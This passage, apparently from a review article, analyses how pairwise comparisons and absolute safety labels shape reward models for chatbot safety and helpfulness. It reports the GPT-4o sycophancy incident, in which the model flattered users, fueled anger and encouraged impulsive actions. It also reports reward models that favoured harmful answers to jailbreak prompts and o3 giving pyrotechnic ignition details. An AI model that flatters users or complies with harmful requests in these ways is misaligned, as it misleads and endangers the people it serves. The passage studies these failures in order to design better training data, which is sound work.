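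The AI graders' ratings also help explain the lead in helpfulness. The graders rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, and Yuan and colleagues counted only the ratings of safe answers. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised the average by more than a full point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. The refusal-trained model often answered malicious prompts with a flat refusal, which scored a 1, while the safe-completion model offered warnings or safe alternatives. Much of the lead in the human comparisons may also have come from malicious prompts.

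The human helpfulness choices were not restricted to safe answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the exact current, battery type and wire length needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge. The refusal-trained o3 gives the specifications, while GPT-5 withholds them and suggests safety standards and manufacturers' data. A reviewer could reasonably find o3's answer more helpful because it contains the dangerous details. Some of o3's wins on helpfulness may therefore have come from unsafe answers. If so, its 32% overstates how often its answer was both safe and more helpful.

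Later OpenAI documents also use absolute safety measures. In the safety report for GPT-5.2, OpenAI gives the share of outputs that were "not unsafe" for prompts that combined text with disallowed images. Staff who checked the failures in a self-harm test found that the grader had marked some acceptable outputs as unsafe.

### Safe chatbots that people still wanted to talk to

Developers also weigh safety against qualities other than helpfulness, such as how engaging a chatbot is. Before chatbots became general assistants, researchers often asked whether people enjoyed talking to them. Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot can be safe by always giving noncommittal replies, but nobody would want to talk to it for long. They therefore tested whether they could make BlenderBot safer without making it less engaging.

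They used comparisons to measure engagement. Crowdworkers read two conversations, one with a modified chatbot and one with the original BlenderBot, and answered the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" For safety, three other people judged each chatbot's reply in the 180 hostile conversations. Several of the modified chatbots used a filter that replaced any reply flagged as unsafe with a change of subject.

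| Chatbot | Acceptable replies | Chosen over the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| With a filter trained on hostile conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| With a filter for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |
| With both filters | 96.6% | 51% |
| Retrained to change the subject itself | 75.6% | 46% |

The filter trained on hostile conversations greatly improved safety with no significant loss of engagement, but the two measures came from different conversations. People judged engagement in ordinary chats, where this filter rarely changed anything, and safety in hostile ones, where it often did. The comparison shows that users who do not provoke the chatbot would hardly notice the filter, but not whether people who raise a difficult subject would find the filtered replies engaging.

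The comparisons may also have been too imprecise to detect a small loss. Another filtered chatbot won 45% of comparisons, which was not significantly different from 50%. The chatbot won 37% with the topic filter alone, but 51% when the second filter was added. Two filters should change the subject at least as often as one, so the 37% result may be partly due to chance.

The way a chatbot avoided unsafe replies also mattered. A version of BlenderBot trained to give bland, safe replies won only 40% of comparisons, a significant loss, while a version trained to change the subject won 46%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a new subject is more interesting. Either kind of evasion would be labeled safe if the reply itself was harmless. Someone who asked the second version about acetaminophen might get a question about favorite movies, which could be rated safe and engaging in these tests but would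 not help.

Comparisons and absolute labels can detect some of the same harms despite their different formats. Bai and colleagues later applied one of their reward models, which was trained on comparisons, to conversations from Xu's dataset. The model gave significantly lower scores to replies that people had labeled harmful than to the others. This shows that the two kinds of judgment agree on average, but not what score would make a good safety threshold.

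### When users' ratings rewarded flattery

Absolute feedback may reward charm less than pairwise feedback does, because a person who rates one answer does not see a more charming alternative. In the experiments with AI judges, assertive or flattering rewrites changed fewer of the judges' ratings than of their pairwise choices. But charming answers can still get higher ratings if the rating records whether users liked the answer.

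In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favor agreeable answers.

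A thumbs rating is an absolute judgment on a scale with almost no anchoring. Users decide for themselves whether a thumbs-up means that an answer was correct, kind or what they hoped to hear. They also usually rate an answer before they know its consequences. Someone with a toothache might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that approves a double dose of acetaminophen, long before any sign of liver damage appears. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, acknowledges that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

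Even a useful signal can cause this problem if it gets too much weight. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If training uses a weighted average of the two, the candid answer scores higher until the thumbs reward reaches 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher beyond that. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or said whether the main signal came from comparisons or ratings.

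Comparisons did not catch the problem before launch either. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the overall result was favorable. OpenAI did not publish separate results for each measure, so the thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences may have favored different versions, but any difference was not enough to stop the launch.

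Absolute safety tests did not prevent the problem either. The tests that could block a launch mainly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The main warning came from expert testers who had spent time with the model and thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had liked it. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

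The case provides little evidence that either format protects against flattery, because thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences both recorded what users liked. Asking raters a specific question, such as whether an answer endorses a dangerous plan, could have exposed the problem in either format if the raters could recognize the danger.

OpenAI has continued to train on user preferences. Its safety report for GPT-5 describes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The company trains the router on how often users prefer responses, when they switch models, and how often answers are correct. Measuring correctness may help counter a preference for pleasant but wrong answers, but it offers less protection on personal questions with no agreed answer.

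### What earns votes on question-and-answer sites

Votes on public websites are evidence of what people reward outside chatbots. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Because some questions were seen by more people than others, they ranked answers by votes only against other answers to the same question. They used an AI model to score a sample of 3,600 answers for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and expressive writing. People also scored a subset of these answers, and the model's scores closely matched theirs.

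Answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more expressive writing, and slightly less explicit reasoning. Readers vote on each answer separately, as with a thumbs-up, although they can see other answers on the page. The correlation suggests that feedback on single answers can reward an appealing style, but style may not have caused the votes, because answers posted early or by popular writers may also get more of them.

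Language models did not match people's preferences. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to write answers for higher levels of engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. AI judges were also poor at predicting which human answers had earned the most votes. Their average rank correlation with the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, depending on the model, so a developer could not safely replace real users with them to test for engagement.

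In a separate test, 100 annotators directly compared AI answers with human answers from the websites and chose which they would rather like or endorse. They still chose the AI answer 60.4% of the time, although they thought the human answer looked more human-written in 93.3% of comparisons. At first glance, this suggests that people vote for emotional answers but prefer answers with visible reasoning when they see two side by side.

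However, the annotators were not the people who had voted, and the AI answers may have differed from the human ones in completeness or polish as well as reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues revised AI answers to remove excessive explanation, the win rate was 67.4%, slightly higher than before. The two confidence intervals overlap, so this may not be a real improvement, but the result doesn't suggest that the annotators liked the AI answers for their explicit reasoning.

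The study did not measure safety, and emotional appeal is not harmful in itself. A warm answer about acetaminophen may persuade a frightened person to call a poison-control line when a cold one would not. But if readers would also vote for an equally warm answer that gives the wrong dose, their votes cannot show which of the two answers is safe.

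## What models learn from each kind of judgment

What a reward model learns depends partly on what the data record about each judgment. If a developer mixes choices about helpfulness with choices about harmlessness without recording which is which, the model learns a compromise that perhaps no rater intended. Absolute labels can prevent some of these problems, but they lose other information.

### Pooling two questions into one score

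Suppose a developer collects comparisons of the three acetaminophen answers, asking raters to pick the more helpful answer in 60% of them and the less harmful one in the other 40%. The developer then trains one reward model on all the choices. For each comparison, the model receives the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not the question the rater was asked. The full answer always beats the bounded one on helpfulness and always loses on harmlessness, so it wins 60% of the pooled comparisons between them. The reward model therefore learns a mild preference for the full answer.

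*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not in the model's input, such as the missing question or the rater's identity. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

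Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins on average:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here r is the fitted score, z stands for the answers that y is compared with, and σ is the logistic function. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count also has the higher score.

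The next table compares the Borda counts with what would happen if raters scored each answer from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average, weighted 60:40 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Bounded | 8 | 9 | 8.4 | 50% |
| Full | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |

The pooled comparisons rank the unsafe full answer first. The bounded answer is almost as helpful and much safer, but its narrow loss on helpfulness counts as much as its large win on safety. A model trained to predict the ratings would approach the weighted average and rank the bounded answer first. That ranking assumes that a point is worth the same on both scales, which would need justification.

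Changing the mix of questions would not help the bounded answer. The full answer wins if more than half the comparisons are about helpfulness, and the refusal wins if fewer than half are. The first Anthropic study had slightly more comparisons on helpfulness than on harmlessness, which would narrowly favor the full answer. But that study mostly asked the two questions about different kinds of conversation, so a reward model could often infer from the prompt which question was asked.

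The outcome also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the developer adds a clumsier version of the bounded answer, which loses to the original on both questions but still falls between the refusal and the full answer. The original now wins 67% of its comparisons on average and the full answer still wins 60%, so the original comes first even though nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can distort reward models in this way, and language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

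Developers often replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. The full answer would then come first again, because it beats each of the others by 60% to 40%.

Pooling is less of a problem when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons then rank answers in the same order as their average value. The example doesn't meet this condition, because switching from helpfulness to safety changes the full answer's rating by 10 points and the bounded answer's by only 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving less weight to extreme values is sometimes desirable, since letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide can be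 dangerous.

### An early test with jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They trained one model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, one on its harmlessness comparisons and one on both. Each model scored a safe answer and a harmful answer to each jailbreak prompt. The last column shows how often each model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

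| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

These 2023 results are mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate the conflict. A harmful answer to a jailbreak often does more of what the user asked, so it wins helpfulness comparisons. The 25.1% rate does not confirm the Borda result, because almost any compromise between the two datasets would produce a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%, though a separate experiment with artificial data did match the Borda counts closely. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the rates show which answers training would have rewarded but not how a chatbot would have behaved.

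Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. An answer that does well on one question and badly on the other gets a wide range, and developers can rank answers by the low end. Ranking this way cut one version's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% and left its accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, trained a set of reward models that could each fit different raters' preferences. The set's preference for harmful answers was 17.6% when they used its average score and 15.0% when they used a low score.

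Both methods estimate which question each rater answered, but Anthropic already had this information. They are more useful when nobody recorded the question or when raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

### How labels give a reward model a safety threshold

*Safe RLHF* keeps the two questions apart. As in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe and then compare answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness choices train a reward model, R. The harmlessness choices and the labels together train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. If w is the more harmful answer in a pair and l the less harmful one, the cost model's loss for that pair is

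loss = −log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s(w) × C(w)) − log σ(s(l) × C(l))

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one.

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which by itself would leave the zero of the scale arbitrary. The other two terms treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Unsafe answers should be more harmful than this one, and safe answers less harmful.

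For example, suppose the bounded answer has a safe label and a cost of −1, while the full answer has an unsafe label and a cost of 1. The loss is 0.13 + 0.31 + 0.31, or about 0.75. If we add 3 to both costs, the first term stays at 0.13, but the loss rises to 2.27 because the bounded answer now has a positive cost despite its safe label. The labels therefore determine where zero falls on the cost scale, which the comparisons can't do.

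The next step is to train the language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on cost:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

E is the average over prompts x and the model's answers y, and d is a margin that developers can use to make the limit stricter. In practice, training maximizes E[R] − λ(E[C] + d), where λ is the weight on cost. Training raises λ while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it once the model is within the limit.

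The researchers would have preferred to require a cost of 0 or less for every answer, but this is hard to enforce during training, so they limited the average cost instead. Very safe answers can therefore offset dangerous ones. If ninety answers have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which meets the limit when d is 0 even though a tenth of the answers are unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this. One requires high confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and another constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its average.

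### What the separate questions and labels achieved

Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often on helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) than on a single overall preference (61.65%). When researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgments and less than 80% of the overall ones. These figures support asking separate questions but provide little evidence on whether to use pairwise or absolute judgments, because the researchers used comparisons throughout.

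Over three rounds of training, the small model Alpaca-7B gained 364 Elo points in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness, according to human comparisons. The share of its answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Both qualities improved, so this weak starting model evidently did not have to trade one for the other. The researchers also added new adversarial prompts after the first round, so the cost model was not the only source of the improvement.

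The researchers compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the adjustable weight. GPT-4, rather than people, judged these results. Once the adjustable weight stops changing, both methods have the same objective, so a fixed weight that the researchers did not try might have worked as well. The adjustable weight would still save developers from searching for the right fixed weight.

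Labels alone were not enough either. When the researchers replaced the cost model with a classifier that predicted only whether an answer was safe, harmlessness improved much less. Comparisons may have helped because they show which of two unsafe answers is worse, so training can reward a less harmful answer even if it is still unsafe.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that comparisons influence the cost model too much. Six answers to one prompt form 15 pairs but have only six labels, and comparing two harmless answers forces the model to give one a higher cost. The paper gives two examples of safe answers that the model scored as unsafe. However, the published loss includes both answers' labels for every pair, so the 15 comparison terms come with 30 label terms. Two safe answers can also have different costs without either rising above zero, where answers count as unsafe. The examples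 show that the cost model makes mistakes, but the imbalance between pairs and labels may not be the cause.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training combines two absolute scores. For each answer, one reward model gives a helpfulness score, h, and another gives a safety score, s, both from 0 to 1. Yuan and colleagues define the reward as

r = h × s

An answer that severely violates the safety policy has an s of 0, so it gets no credit no matter how helpful it is. A borderline violation gets partial credit. An answer can score well on h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative, so the model can still get credit for helping when it cannot safely do everything the user wants.

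The table applies this reward and the one from *Safe RLHF* to the acetaminophen answers, using invented scores.

| Answer | h | s | h × s | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | −2 | −3 |
| Bounded | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1 | −1 |
| Full | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |

The product ranks the bounded answer first. So does a rule that every answer must have a cost of 0 or less, because it excludes the full answer and the bounded one has the highest reward of those left. An average-cost limit can allow the full answer. If this were the only prompt and d were 0, the best strategy would be to give the full answer a third of the time and the bounded answer otherwise, for an average cost of 0. Setting d to 1 would remove the full answer from that strategy.

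An error in the safety score affects each method differently. In the next table, the safety model becomes more lenient toward the full answer while the other scores stay the same. The last two columns show how often the best strategy gives the full answer.

| Scores for the full answer | Its product (bounded: 0.76) | Limit on every answer | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: s = 0.2, C = 2 | 0.20 | 0% | 33% |
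| Too lenient: s = 0.5, C = 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 50% |
| Danger missed: s = 0.8, C = −0.5 | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

Under a limit on every answer, an error matters only if it moves the cost across zero, which changes whether the answer is allowed. Under a limit on the average, even an error that leaves the answer on the correct side of zero allows more dangerous answers. With the product, an error in s changes the reward by h times the error. Overrating safety by 0.3 therefore adds 0.30 to the full answer's reward but would add only 0.24 to the bounded answer's. Overrating safety raises the reward most for the most helpful answers, which often include dangerous ones.

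The product also has no firm threshold between its extremes. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.6 scores higher than a completely safe one with h = 0.5. Developers who consider s = 0.6 unacceptable would need a separate rule to exclude such answers.

The product only makes sense if both scores have a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Adding 3 to all three safety scores would not change which answer is safer in any pair, but the full answer would then have a higher product than the bounded one (3.20 versus 3.16).

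In an OpenAI test with 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. We would expect this difference if the penalty grows with severity, but the models also differed in many other ways. Neither this test nor the human evaluation compared multiplying the scores with another way of combining them.

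### Why rankings cannot always identify the better model

Even perfectly consistent raters may not provide enough information to choose between two models. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method using only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always select the model its developer would most prefer, however many comparisons it has.

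The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous dosing error that model B makes on one prompt, while B writes a more elegant answer on the other. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the dosing error and prefers A, while the other cares more about elegance and prefers B. Their comparison data are identical, so any method must select the same model for both, and that model will be the wrong choice for one of them.

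The theorem still allows some uses of choices. Raters could choose directly which of the two improvements, made on different prompts, matters more. The theorem also assumes that repeating a comparison always gives the same verdict. If raters chose inconsistently and the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the responses' win rates would reveal the size of each difference. Whitfill and Slocum object that raters would prefer the corrected response almost 100% of the time whether the correction fixed a spelling mistake or a medical error, so win rates would make the two corrections look equally important.

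Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that inconsistent choices do not solve the problem when people have different values. They assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, makes one comparison and values every answer between 0 and 1. If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, every method has a worst case in which the best possible average satisfaction is about 2.5 times what the method achieves. Typical losses may be much smaller.

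### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 of these amounts from five labelers, using pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. The labelers reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer.

The researchers then trained one model on the choices and another on the amounts, using two versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. On pairs held back from training, the version trained on amounts predicted the amounts with 55.92% less squared error. This suggests that the amounts follow a pattern that a model can learn, but the comparison favors the version trained on them. Squared error also penalizes predictions on the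 wrong scale, even if they put the pairs in the right order.

A more direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers chose between the answers, gave amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on amounts selected the labeler's preferred model 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for training on choices. The methods disagreed in 48 trials. The percentages imply that the labeler had no preference in 12 of these, and that training on amounts selected the preferred model in 32 of the others and training on choices in 4. This is good evidence that people's amounts match their own overall preferences. But the researchers had tried several designs and expanded this one after promising early results, which may have exaggerated the advantage of amounts.

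The gains were less clear when they trained a chatbot on the real data:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

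Training on amounts seems to have made the model respond less to style and more to more valuable differences. However, the scores in the first row varied greatly with a setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. At a looser setting, the model scored 50% when trained on choices and 65% when trained on amounts. At a stricter one, both scores were 34%, worse than guessing. In a simulation, training on strength of preference raised the average reward by about 50%, but the researchers calculated those strengths from a known reward, so the data had none of the noise in human answers.

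### Are stated payments reliable enough?

The amounts themselves may be unreliable. The labelers never spent any money, and although Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding no major difference between real and hypothetical payments, that research did not concern chatbot answers. Whitfill and Slocum also mixed two scales, since some labelers gave amounts of money and others gave values relative to a reference improvement.

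In the betting experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic, people often put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. That reversal is unlikely here, because labelers saw both answers and priced the difference between them. The lawsuit experiment by Sunstein and colleagues is more worrying. People awarded much more for an injury after seeing a financial case, so a labeler's price for correcting a dosing error might also depend on the other errors that come to mind. This effect would distort comparisons across prompts, which the amounts are meant to allow.

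Five labelers are also too few to represent chatbot users. Only one person judged each pair in the training data, so a labeler's habits cannot be separated from real differences between the answers. On a small set that several people judged, agreement was about 67%, but the paper does not explain how this figure was calculated. Whitfill and Slocum scaled each labeler's amounts to have the same spread. This corrects for some labelers being more generous than others, but it would also hide a real difference if one labeler received more serious errors than another.

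These doubts affect only the dataset, since the theorem does not depend on data. Five well-trained labelers could be enough if their job were to apply one developer's priorities, which is the situation the theorem describes. Payment may still be a poor measure of safety. A user might pay for a dangerous answer that would hurt someone else, and a labeler who misses a dosing error will not pay to correct it. Experts could instead grade the severity of each failure on a scale with written descriptions. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because a score of 5 is not worth five times a score of 1, but even rough grades would distinguish a fatal dosing error from a spelling mistake.

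### Training on labels without any pairs

Developers can also train directly on absolute labels. The best-known method is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives its value function:

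v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable answer

v = λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable answer

Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training started, z is the reference point, and β controls how sharply the value changes. Training raises v, which makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. Developers use λ_D to weight desirable answers and λ_U to weight undesirable ones. If 2% of answers are undesirable, making λ_U 49 times as large as λ_D would give both groups the same total weight.

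KTO can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are easier to collect than comparisons. According to *SLIME* (2026), KTO can handle very unbalanced labels and has matched or exceeded DPO's performance. A related method, Binary Classifier Optimization, trains the model to predict the labels. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) reports that this method's loss is provably at least as large as DPO's, so reducing it also limits DPO's loss on pairs.

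Absolute labels work better when both answers are unsafe, because DPO has to favor one of them, while KTO can make both less likely. They work less well when both answers are acceptable, because KTO doesn't favor the bounded answer over the refusal if raters label both safe. If the label instead records whether a user liked the answer, training on it can reward the kind of flattery that OpenAI encountered with GPT-4o. Raters with different thresholds will also label the same answer differently.

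The curve in KTO gives an answer the most influence when r is close to z, and less as r moves away. With β = 1, an answer 4 units from the reference point has about one-fourteenth of the maximum influence. This limits the damage from mislabeled answers that are very hard for the model to learn, but it could also give a correct label on a rare, dangerous answer too little influence. KTO also does not distinguish degrees of harm unless developers give severe failures extra weight.

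### Reward models that predict a rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines the two kinds of data in one reward model. For each answer, the model predicts the probability of every score from 1 to 9. It learns from comparisons by maximizing the probability that the preferred answer's score is higher:

P(A beats B) = Σ p_A(i) × p_B(j), summed over all scores i > j

The spread of the predicted scores can show that raters disagree. If 60% of the probability for the full answer is on 9 and 40% is on 1, a developer would want to see that split, which the average of 5.8 doesn't show. The paper's quality labels set a standard for the scores, with 1–3 for bad answers, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones.

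These labels did more to make the scores meaningful than to improve the rankings. With a 32-billion-parameter model, they cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. In a test with 100 good and 100 bad answers chosen by experts, the version without labels already scored most good answers above 5 and most bad ones below 5. The labels moved the scores of good answers toward 7–9 and those of bad answers toward 1–3.

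Rankings improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. The researchers suspect that their general-purpose labels were noisy, because AI models produced them and people made only simple corrections. More detailed labels from people gave steadier gains in role-playing, where the overall score rose from 68.1 to 70.2. These tests don't show whether an answer that scores 7 is safe, because the labels described overall quality. Keeping a well-written but dangerous answer from earning a 7 would require a separate scale for harm.

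### Which labels to collect for each pair

A useful record of a pair would include both the comparisons and information that they cannot provide. The table lists what a developer could collect.

| Record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Separate choices for helpfulness and harmlessness | A pooled reward model cannot tell which question a rater answered |
| A safe or unsafe label for each answer | Choices do not determine a safety threshold |
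| A severity grade for each unsafe answer | Choices do not show which failures matter most across prompts |
| The rater's identity and instructions | Both can affect judgments without appearing in the answers |

The strength of each preference would also help, but it cannot replace the safety label, because a rater may strongly prefer one unsafe answer to another or slightly prefer one safe answer to another. It also cannot replace the severity grade unless its scale means the same thing for every prompt.

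An overall choice is worth collecting for a sample of pairs, alongside the separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. When one answer is safer and the other more helpful, the combined data show how much safety people would give up for more help. Raters agree less on the overall choice, though, and training on it alone would hide how they weighed the two qualities.

Ideally, raters should label an answer's safety without seeing the other answer, so that a refusal or a more dangerous answer does not shift their standard. A second rater should label some of the same answers to show whether some raters are stricter than others. Where harm is hard to recognize without a comparison, an expert could review answers that were labeled safe but clearly lost the comparison on harmlessness.

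Safety labels need not add much work. Six answers to one prompt form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on both helpfulness and harmlessness takes 30 choices, while labeling each answer for safety takes only six. A developer who already has many comparisons and can make only one addition should start with safety labels, because more comparisons would not supply a safety threshold.
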